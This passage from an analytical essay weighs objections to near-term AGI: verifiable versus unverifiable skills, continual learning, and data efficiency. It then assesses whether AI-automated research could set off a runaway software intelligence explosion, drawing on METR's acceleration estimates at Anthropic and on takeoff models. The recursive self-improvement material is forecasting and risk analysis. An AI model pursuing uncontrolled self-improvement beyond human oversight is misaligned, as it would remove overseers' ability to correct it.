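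However, mathematics is as verifiable as code, or more so. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October and by the next day had a version that Lean could check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 Fable agents put an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours. Mathematicians had also already chosen and stated both problems. The proofs are strong evidence that skill extends from one verifiable field to another, but they give little evidence of skill at work that can't be checked this way.

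Forecasting is further from coding, because a forecaster estimating the chance of a ceasefire or an election result has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, and no program can check the forecast when it is made. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals' team finished 0.26 points per question ahead, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

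A sceptic could reply that forecasts can eventually be checked against events, so developers can train a model on thousands of past questions as long as it has not already seen the outcomes. That is true, but it weakens another part of the sceptic's case, because whether a refund button will increase sales is also a question about the future, and a system that forecasts well has some of the judgement needed to answer it. The system would still need someone to think of the question, since forecasting tournaments supply theirs.

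The ARC-AGI puzzles, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Bouchard pointed out in October 2025 that people could solve nearly all the puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, while the best AI systems solved fewer than 30%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 95% and Fable 5.1 90%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*.

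These scores show that models can solve some problems that don't closely resemble their training examples. But each puzzle has one exact answer, so this is another verifiable task. McDermott's warning about labels also applies, because the test has "AGI" in its name, but a system that solves 95% of the puzzles is not necessarily 95% of the way to AGI.

### Which objections survive

Models now produce acceptable freelance work, settle open problems in mathematics and tie with professional forecasters, so the simplest version of the objection, that AI is good at code and little else, is now false. These models are not narrow like Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

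Szabo's claim that data means almost nothing to a computer has also failed in practice, and his prediction that specialised machines would easily beat general ones is doing badly so far. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Fable 5.2 beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots, and did some tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it for. This also counts against Mitchell's argument about the body, since the model learned mainly from text and images. Still, moving two simulated arms is a small part of what a child can do, and the model failed at about a third of it.

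Szabo's point about simulation has held up much better. Progress has been most dramatic where a computer can check the result, and agents are still weak where success depends on what somebody wanted but did not say. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly even though people have to judge its projects, so agents can also improve at work that a computer cannot check. Some of that improvement may have carried over from training on tasks that a computer can check, and some may have come from developers paying experts to judge other kinds of work. We cannot tell from the published scores how much came from each.

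Bouchard is also still right that coding results alone don't show that a model can do everything else. Skills in many fields have improved together, but that could be because developers spent more on all of them. The objection matters less than it did in 2025, though, because researchers now measure models' skills in many of the other fields directly.

Dreyfus's version is the hardest to test, because a defender can always say that the models have only climbed a taller tree. For the objection to be useful, its defenders have to name an ability that present methods will not reach. Dreyfus chose common sense, which no longer works well in its old form. A better candidate is the ability to notice, without being told, that a piece of work is bad or unwanted.

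*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, describes how Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested Fable 5.2. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and concluded that the model was "almost" there. It wrote a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had submitted it. But he repeatedly ran into problems that the model had not noticed itself. When he asked for an engaging version of a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it first built a dull fifteen-week website with tests, then a childish game about ringing bells. It fixed the course in minutes once Mollick told it what was wrong. It also wrote a research paper with a clever design, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model had answered every criticism with another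 analysis and never cut anything.

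## Can AI systems learn a job the way a person does?

A human assistant who had heard Mollick's complaints about the literature course would probably remember them when starting the next course, but the model would need somebody to remind it. Some sceptics consider this ability to learn from experience the most important thing current AI lacks. They accept that models have many skills, but say that models are poor at acquiring new ones.

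The sceptics' objection combines two complaints, one about continual learning and one about data efficiency. Continual learning means acquiring lasting skills and knowledge while doing a job, after the main training has ended. Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A system could learn continually without being data-efficient. For example, a model might update itself every night but need a thousand corrections to change one habit, which would make it too slow a learner for most people to want to work with.

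### What changes when a model learns

A model's output depends on its weights and its context, the text it is processing. Developers adjust the weights during training. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on the weights, so an ordinary user can change only the context.

A model can still pick up a lot within a conversation. If a user rewrites one of its paragraphs, the model uses the new version when predicting the next paragraph, so its suggestions move towards the user's style. All of this is lost when the conversation ends, and some may be lost sooner. The model stores intermediate results for every word so far, so a long conversation needs a lot of memory, and many products replace the older parts with a summary. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel found that after such a summary, the coding agent Claude Code would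 often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Stored notes last longer. The agent writes text files as it works, and software later adds the relevant ones to its context. But notes can hold only what somebody can put into words, and the software has to find the right one at the right moment. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticises Claude's memory system for routinely bringing up irrelevant details, such as the user's job search at the end of an answer about fruit flies.

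Retraining a model changes its weights. It makes the same kind of small adjustments as the original training but calculates them from new examples, and nothing in that calculation protects older skills. Suppose a model had a single weight *w*, with an error of (*w* − 1)² on an old task and (*w* − 3)² on a new one. Training on the old task sets *w* to 1. Training only on the new task then moves it to 3, which raises the error on the old task from 0 to 4. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on both tasks together would set *w* to 2, with an error of 1 on each. A real network has billions of weights, so some setting may do both tasks well, but retraining is steered towards such a setting only if the old task is still included in the error being reduced.

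IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy. Developers can mix old examples in with the new ones, add extra capacity for new skills, or limit how far important weights move. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, takes the last approach. It minimises

new error + (*λ*/2) Σ *Fᵢ* (*wᵢ* − *wᵢ*\*)²,

where *wᵢ*\* is the value of weight *i* after the old training, *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight, and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. If *λ* is too small the model forgets, and if it is too large the model hardly learns.

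Cost is another reason why few people have a model retrained just for them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 makes full use of its hardware only when it is generating more than 2,400 answers at once with the same weights. One person with a private set of weights might need over a hundred times as much computing power per answer as someone using a shared model. Large organisations could afford this more easily, because they have enough staff and agents to send a private copy many requests at once.

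### Why Patel still hired people

Patel made continual learning central to the debate in June 2025 with *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), an essay on the site of his interview show, the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building tools to help produce the show. He asked models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. These were short, self-contained language tasks, which should suit language models well.

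When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few suggestions were bad and he rewrote them. After about four paragraphs it began to make good suggestions, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving written notes to the next beginner. He argued that no set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first try.

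Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He admitted he saw no obvious way to add such learning to current models, but he thought seven years was a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had just come out seven years earlier.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also noted that AI companies were paying suppliers for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, because they could then pick up Excel as a new employee does. If they won't, he argued, AGI is not imminent. He defined AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he thought human-level continual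 learning might take another five to ten years.

This argument leaves out the possibility that the companies are unsure. They have customers now, and teaching a model a skill may pay for itself within a year even if the skill is obsolete in three. They also need to teach a skill only once for every copy of the model to have it, which Patel accepted as a good reason to build in common tools. Their spending suggests that they are not counting on a human-like learner within months, but it is weak evidence of what they expect by 2030.

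Patel makes a better case with a story about a biologist he met at a dinner. Her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the dinner replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because it isn't worth building a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. Many jobs are full of tasks like these, and people learn them from a few examples and a colleague's explanation.

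### How much experience does a learner need?

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the learner already knows and how much practice it gets. On this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice can make up for slow learning. His puzzles therefore use unfamiliar rules, but a high score doesn't show how much a model practised on similar puzzles beforehand.

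AI models train on far more language than a person encounters. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person who hears and sees 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because words are only part of what a child takes in, and no adult knows as many subjects as a model does. Even so, a person can learn a profession such as medicine from far less text than a model trains on.

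Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers the problem fundamental. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means applying what one has learned to cases unlike the examples. A learner who generalises badly needs examples of every variation, and so tends to need more data.

Yarrow Bouchard drew a much stronger conclusion from the same weakness in late 2025. Bouchard's main example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compared this with a professional who had played for 16 hours a day from birth until the age of 35, or about 23 years in total. Even with that unrealistically high estimate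 of human practice, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

Bouchard argued that developers could not make up for this by supplying thousands of times more experience. For many skills the data does not exist. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions or closed-door business negotiations are available, for example, because they are private. Conditions also change, so a skill learned from old examples goes out of date. Some top players thought AlphaStar stopped rising through the league because its opponents played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it.

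Bouchard also saw computing power as an obstacle, citing Toby Ord's calculation that repeating the increase developers had already made in reinforcement learning would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. From all his arguments, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

AlphaStar is a poor guide to how fast a current model picks up a new task, because it had no knowledge beyond StarCraft, whereas a language model starts a new task with a great deal of general knowledge. The best models' time horizon has also kept growing rapidly without waiting for the extra power stations, so developers evidently had other ways to improve them. Patel thinks they mostly used more and better data, and doubts that training itself has become much more data-efficient. If he is right, Bouchard's diagnosis may be correct, even though the weakness has held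 back progress much less than Bouchard expected.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is much harder to defend than the diagnosis. It requires Bouchard to be 99.9% sure both that current methods will fail and that nobody will develop better ones in seven years. Yet Bouchard wrote that nobody knows whether the missing knowledge will come soon or take more than a century. One critic, who agreed that language models would not become AGI, said he would not have objected to a figure of under 20%.

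*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a LessWrong post, makes a more moderate version of the objection. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, accumulated knowledge and skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. According to the post, training mostly builds the first kind, so a model can do very well on a university entrance exam and still be mediocre at many other tasks. But the post also describes the two kinds as continuous, because fewer problems are unfamiliar to a system that has practised a huge range of them.

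### Would longer contexts and frequent retraining be enough?

Some AI researchers think that models can do without human-like learning. Patel set out their case, before answering it, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). They argue that training may be very inefficient, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of conversations. Only learning within a conversation matters to the user, and models have been getting better at that. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context.

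At 2,000 words an hour, 125 eight-hour working days come to two million words. In 2025, some models could take in about a million tokens at once, so that much text is only a few times their limit, although images and video take up much more room. Patel objects that storing everything takes too many resources as experience accumulates. He also thinks people compress what they learn, and that compression helps them apply it elsewhere. For example, a clerk who has handled a thousand invoices doesn't reread them all before handling the next.

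In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz answered Patel's first essay, arguing that many of the problems it described came from using the tools badly. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, he could start each session with a collection of them. If a coding agent undoes an improvement, a comment in the code could explain why it must stay. Developers could also train small sets of extra weights for one user's preferences, or retrain the whole system periodically.

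Mowshowitz added that people forget how much it costs to train a person. Many employees lose money for their employer for years, and an American doctor needs four years of medical school and four of residency after a first degree. A hundred hours spent setting up a model is small by comparison. He was inclined to bet against both Patel's 2032 date and Patel's separate estimate that AI could do a small business's taxes by 2028.

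Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, expected developers to achieve continual learning gradually. They would retrain a model on records of its work every week and later every day, starting with clumsy methods and improving them. In 2025 he gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people learn on the job mainly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he thought these were differences of degree and that both were shrinking.

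Even if AI systems differ from people only in how fast they learn, that difference can be enough to make them impractical to employ. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, imagined an agent that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person. Its employer would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten, and no employer would accept that.

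A thousand copies of a model could each attempt a task once, and developers could then retrain the model on all thousand attempts. This works for knowledge that many workplaces share, such as tax rules, but a laboratory may have only a few dozen slides that show its own way of preparing them. The model has to learn this kind of local knowledge from very few examples, either in its context or through more data-efficient training.

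Shared experience also helps less where nobody can repeat an attempt. Patel calls a task "grindable" if a thousand agents can try it from the same starting point, as they can with programming but not with an election, which nobody can rerun.

### If models need a new method

Suppose that longer contexts and frequent retraining do fall short. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that AGI could still arrive soon. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In the form that gives his numbers, if the last great advance came *a* years ago, the chance that the next one comes within *t* years is

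*t* / (*a* + *t*).

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years and an even chance within nine. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of something equally important within about five years. Alexander thinks AI companies could exploit a new method quickly because they already have the computing power.

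The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as important as the transformer will take more than 27 years, so it also supports some of the sceptics. The estimate depends heavily on which discoveries count as great, and the next one might not solve continual learning. But new ideas in AI have not usually been decades apart in recent years, so even if AGI needs a new idea, it doesn't follow that AGI is decades away.

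Alexander's readers discussed a more technical objection by the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system trained to imitate people cannot become one that keeps learning on its own. One reader replied that developers now train language models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Another said that a continual learner would need a different design from the start. Nobody has settled this dispute, which affects whether companies can expect to add continual learning to their existing models.

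Researchers are trying several designs. According to Transformer, the human brain avoids catastrophic forgetting because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly while the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Nested Learning also lets different parts of a network change at different speeds. A prototype called Hope beat a standard transformer on tests of language and common sense, but Gabe Goodhart of IBM said the results did not solve the problem of forgetting. He also said businesses trust fixed weights because a system that worked yesterday should work today.

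NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system for robots that predicts the results of actions and corrects itself while planning, such as when an object weighs less than expected. Rich Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" favoured general learning methods, is more ambitious. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, his goal is a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

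The most optimistic forecast for continual learning looks wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that it might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, publicly available agents still rely mostly on notes.

### Patel changes his forecast

Patel (2026) has nevertheless brought his forecast forward. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, he predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, he would probably have said this was most of a decade away.

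Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He has changed his mind about AI research, however, because he now thinks a computer can check enough of its results for models to become very good at it. For example, researchers can measure how well a new model predicts text that they left out of its training. If AI systems speed up research enough, he expects them to overcome their remaining weaknesses within about a year.

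In December 2025 Patel had found this idea "super implausible". He said people were expecting automated researchers to solve a problem that had defeated human researchers for decades, even though the automated ones would lack a child's ability to learn. He compared this to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. Since then, models that don't learn on the job have solved mathematical problems that had also defeated people for decades.

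Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, remains closer to Patel's earlier view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train other models. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". He expects good ideas to become more valuable as engineering gets easier.

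## Could automating software engineering lead to general intelligence?

Lambert and Patel both expect models to become extremely good at the engineering needed to train other models, but they disagree about what will follow. Patel's view is a version of the strongest reply to the sceptics, which is that a coding agent can speed up the research that produces AGI without being generally intelligent itself. The sceptic of 2010 imagined a machine that wrote excellent code but needed people to decide what it should write. AI companies employ people who can decide that, and the companies' priority is to build better models.

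If this reply is correct, sceptics could be right about everything current models lack and still be wrong about the dates.

### From code to better models

Researchers improve a model by testing ideas, such as a new way to arrange the network or choose the training data. They code each idea, try it on a small model and compare the result with the existing method. They test the promising ideas on larger models and use the best ones in the next full training run. Coding agents can write the code, monitor the runs and fix any that crash. The new model is usually a better programmer than the one that helped build it, so the next round of experiments should go faster.

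Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the ideas combine. Anthropic has called the successful ones "compute multipliers". An idea with a multiplier of 2 lets a company get from one chip what it used to get from two. Multiplying the computing power used in training by all the multipliers gives the "effective compute", a rough measure of how capable a model will be. A company that doubles its computing power and finds ideas worth a factor of 3 therefore increases its effective compute sixfold.

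The extreme form of this loop is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software ever faster without more computing hardware. A weaker form of the loop could still bring AGI forward by years.

### Why chip design never ran away

In a 2010 essay that considered such loops, the LessWrong user rwallace argued that each doubling of resources brings roughly the same improvement, a pattern he called the curve of capability. In the late 1980s he had added half a megabyte of memory to his computer, and around 2010 he added 2,048 megabytes to another. The second upgrade was about 4,000 times larger but felt much the same, because each doubled the machine's memory.

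His main example of a loop was chip design. For decades, engineers have used each generation of computers to design the next. But designing each generation in the same time as the last takes twice as much computing power, which uses up the gain. The result was steady exponential growth rather than runaway growth.

A commenter objected that this was only a weak kind of self-improvement, because the bottleneck was the engineers' brains, which weren't being improved. Another commenter, who worked on chip-design software, replied that the software's running time was a major bottleneck. rwallace thought there would always be some bottleneck outside the loop, since information ultimately comes from the real world.

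Another commenter asked rwallace how the world would look different if he was wrong. He replied that people should then be able to demonstrate sustained, faster-than-exponential improvement wherever they can feed the output of a process back into it, as with programming tools and chip design. If he was right, steady exponential improvement would remain the best anyone could get.

In rwallace's theory, the one exception was the origin of human intelligence. Human ancestors' brains only tripled in size over five or six million years, but their abilities grew far more. He thought this was because apes had superb perception and social skills but almost no ability to use symbols, so adding that one ability transformed the rest. He didn't expect AI to repeat this, because researchers were working on every promising approach and none would fall far behind.

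Today's models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they don't retain what they learn while working. If a single new method gave them that ability, rwallace's own theory would allow a sudden jump in capability.

### How much does faster coding speed up research?

Suppose that coding takes up a share *p* of the time a research project needs, and that it becomes *s* times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes 1 − *p* years for everything else and *p*/*s* years for the coding, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

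1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

By Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go. If coding is 60% of a one-year project and becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 years, so research runs about 2.2 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 0.4 years would remain, so research could run at most 2.5 times faster. To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to help with more than 90% of the work, including choosing ideas and interpreting results.

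Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the real speed-up from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, Kwa found that every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagree with him.

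A commenter under Kwa's note argued that if coding was half of the job, and each piece of research still needs the same proportions of coding and other work, even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that people now write more code for each result. Another commenter described a similar pattern in product development, where people could test more ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

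A survey by METR (2026) found a similar gap between speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates put the work at only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents were assessing their own work, and METR's first randomised trial had shown such assessments to be unreliable.

### Waiting for chips

Experiments need computing power as well as code. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week and its researchers used to prepare 80. If agents now prepare 800, the company can still run only 100, a quarter more than before. It will learn much more than that only if the agents also help it choose better experiments or run them with less computing power.

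Agents can already make a program use its chips more efficiently or catch a mistake before it wastes a week of computing. Researchers can also learn a lot from small models, but they still need expensive tests on large models because some methods work only on small ones.

Lambert argued in another 2026 essay that the likely result is "lossy self-improvement". He expects models to become central to their own development but thinks friction will prevent runaway self-improvement. Agents are best at improving one measured quantity, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Each additional agent also contributes less, and all of them share the same limited computing power.

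Lambert's argument is a good reason to expect a smaller speedup than a naive calculation suggests, but it doesn't establish how much smaller. A loop that loses half of each gain could still speed up research considerably.

### When would the loop accelerate?

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, have modelled what would happen if AI did all the research while the hardware stayed the same. The answer depends mainly on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles.

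The reasoning can be simplified as follows. Let *S* be the current efficiency of the software. If *r* is constant, the effort needed to double it is proportional to *S*^(1/*r*). But more efficient software also lets the same chips do more research, so the effort available each month is proportional to *S*. The time needed for the next doubling is the first quantity divided by the second, or *S*^(1/*r* − 1). Each doubling therefore takes

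2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 13 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | about 10 months |

rwallace's premise therefore doesn't support his conclusion. He clarified in the comments that he meant a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that doublings of input give doublings of output. A constant *r* gives exactly such a line. If *r* is less than 1, the loop slows down, as he would expect. If *r* is greater than 1, it outruns any exponential, even though the line stays perfectly straight.

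Forethought's 2025 estimate of *r* ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

The median is so close to 1 that a modest error would mean the loop slows down instead of accelerating. Researchers can estimate *r* only from a period when people did the research and their supply of chips kept growing, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the extra chips. If experiments depend heavily on computing power, *r* will be lower once the supply of chips stops growing. *r* must also fall eventually, because software can't become more efficient forever. The model also starts when AI already does all the research. Before then, the work people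 still do limits the speed-up.

### METR looks inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders much better evidence about how fast the loop is running. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

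Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this conclusion. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data. Anthropic did not pay METR, but let it use its models for free.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

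The result depends heavily on the choice of data. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

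METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but considers this share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers rather than working on its own.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because they came from quick Slack polls and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

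Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued that a tenfold speed-up is nevertheless about what the main result requires. Suppose growth in computing power had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and better software the other half. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double total progress, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.

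Software research needs both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so with the same chips, output grows only as the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raised her rough estimate to ten times as much labour. She compared this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passed in the rest of the world.

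By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to help with more than 90% of researchers' work. Either AI at Anthropic already does far more than write code, or Cotra's chain of assumptions overstates how much extra labour was needed. The second explanation is plausible, because agents that make experiments cheaper and less prone to error save chips as well as labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely for an earlier model.

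### What Anthropic removed

METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but without the details outsiders cannot check the most important claim, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

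METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months. This counts only slightly against Lambert's view. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and is not confident in its conclusion.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it might be about to meet this threshold, but she thought METR's findings showed that the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July.

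### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, had already modelled the loop in detail. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) follows it from an automated coder, which takes over all coding, to superintelligence. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the group published a new forecast.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the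 best human researchers and no AI.

They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways. Extrapolating "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do gave late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their main model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November, and the median date in those was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May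 made the date later, because fewer of the fastest futures fitted both figures.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. The observed speed-up was very unlikely under the group's main model, and the group reached no firm conclusion about why the model was wrong. Keeping only the simulated futures that match the new figure doesn't fix the model.

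The argument that automating software engineering could lead to general intelligence is weakest on research taste, which is close to Brooks's essential difficulty and which benchmarks hardly measure. The tests that models designed for METR improved within a year but were still not useful. That is too little evidence to tell whether models will match the best human researchers in 2027.

Naam's figures for real tasks also count against such forecasts. The length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the original AI 2027 scenario had predicted. He used little data from Anthropic, because the company had not published comparable figures. The index may therefore have risen twice as fast while the agents' usefulness on untidy work improved more slowly.

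Some people who take METR's findings seriously still think the new forecast goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also wrote that he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Has anyone passed rwallace's test?

On an index like Anthropic's, a straight line corresponds roughly to exponential growth in effective compute. If a year's progress used to multiply effective compute by some factor, two years' progress in one year multiplies it by the square of that factor. Growth is then faster, but it is still exponential if the new rate stays constant. Progress meets the test only if its rate keeps rising because of the loop.

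There are some signs that the rate is still rising. METR noted that some growth rates had recently increased again, and the reported benefits to staff doubled within months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models don't fit that interpretation, but Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, so they cover only a few months.

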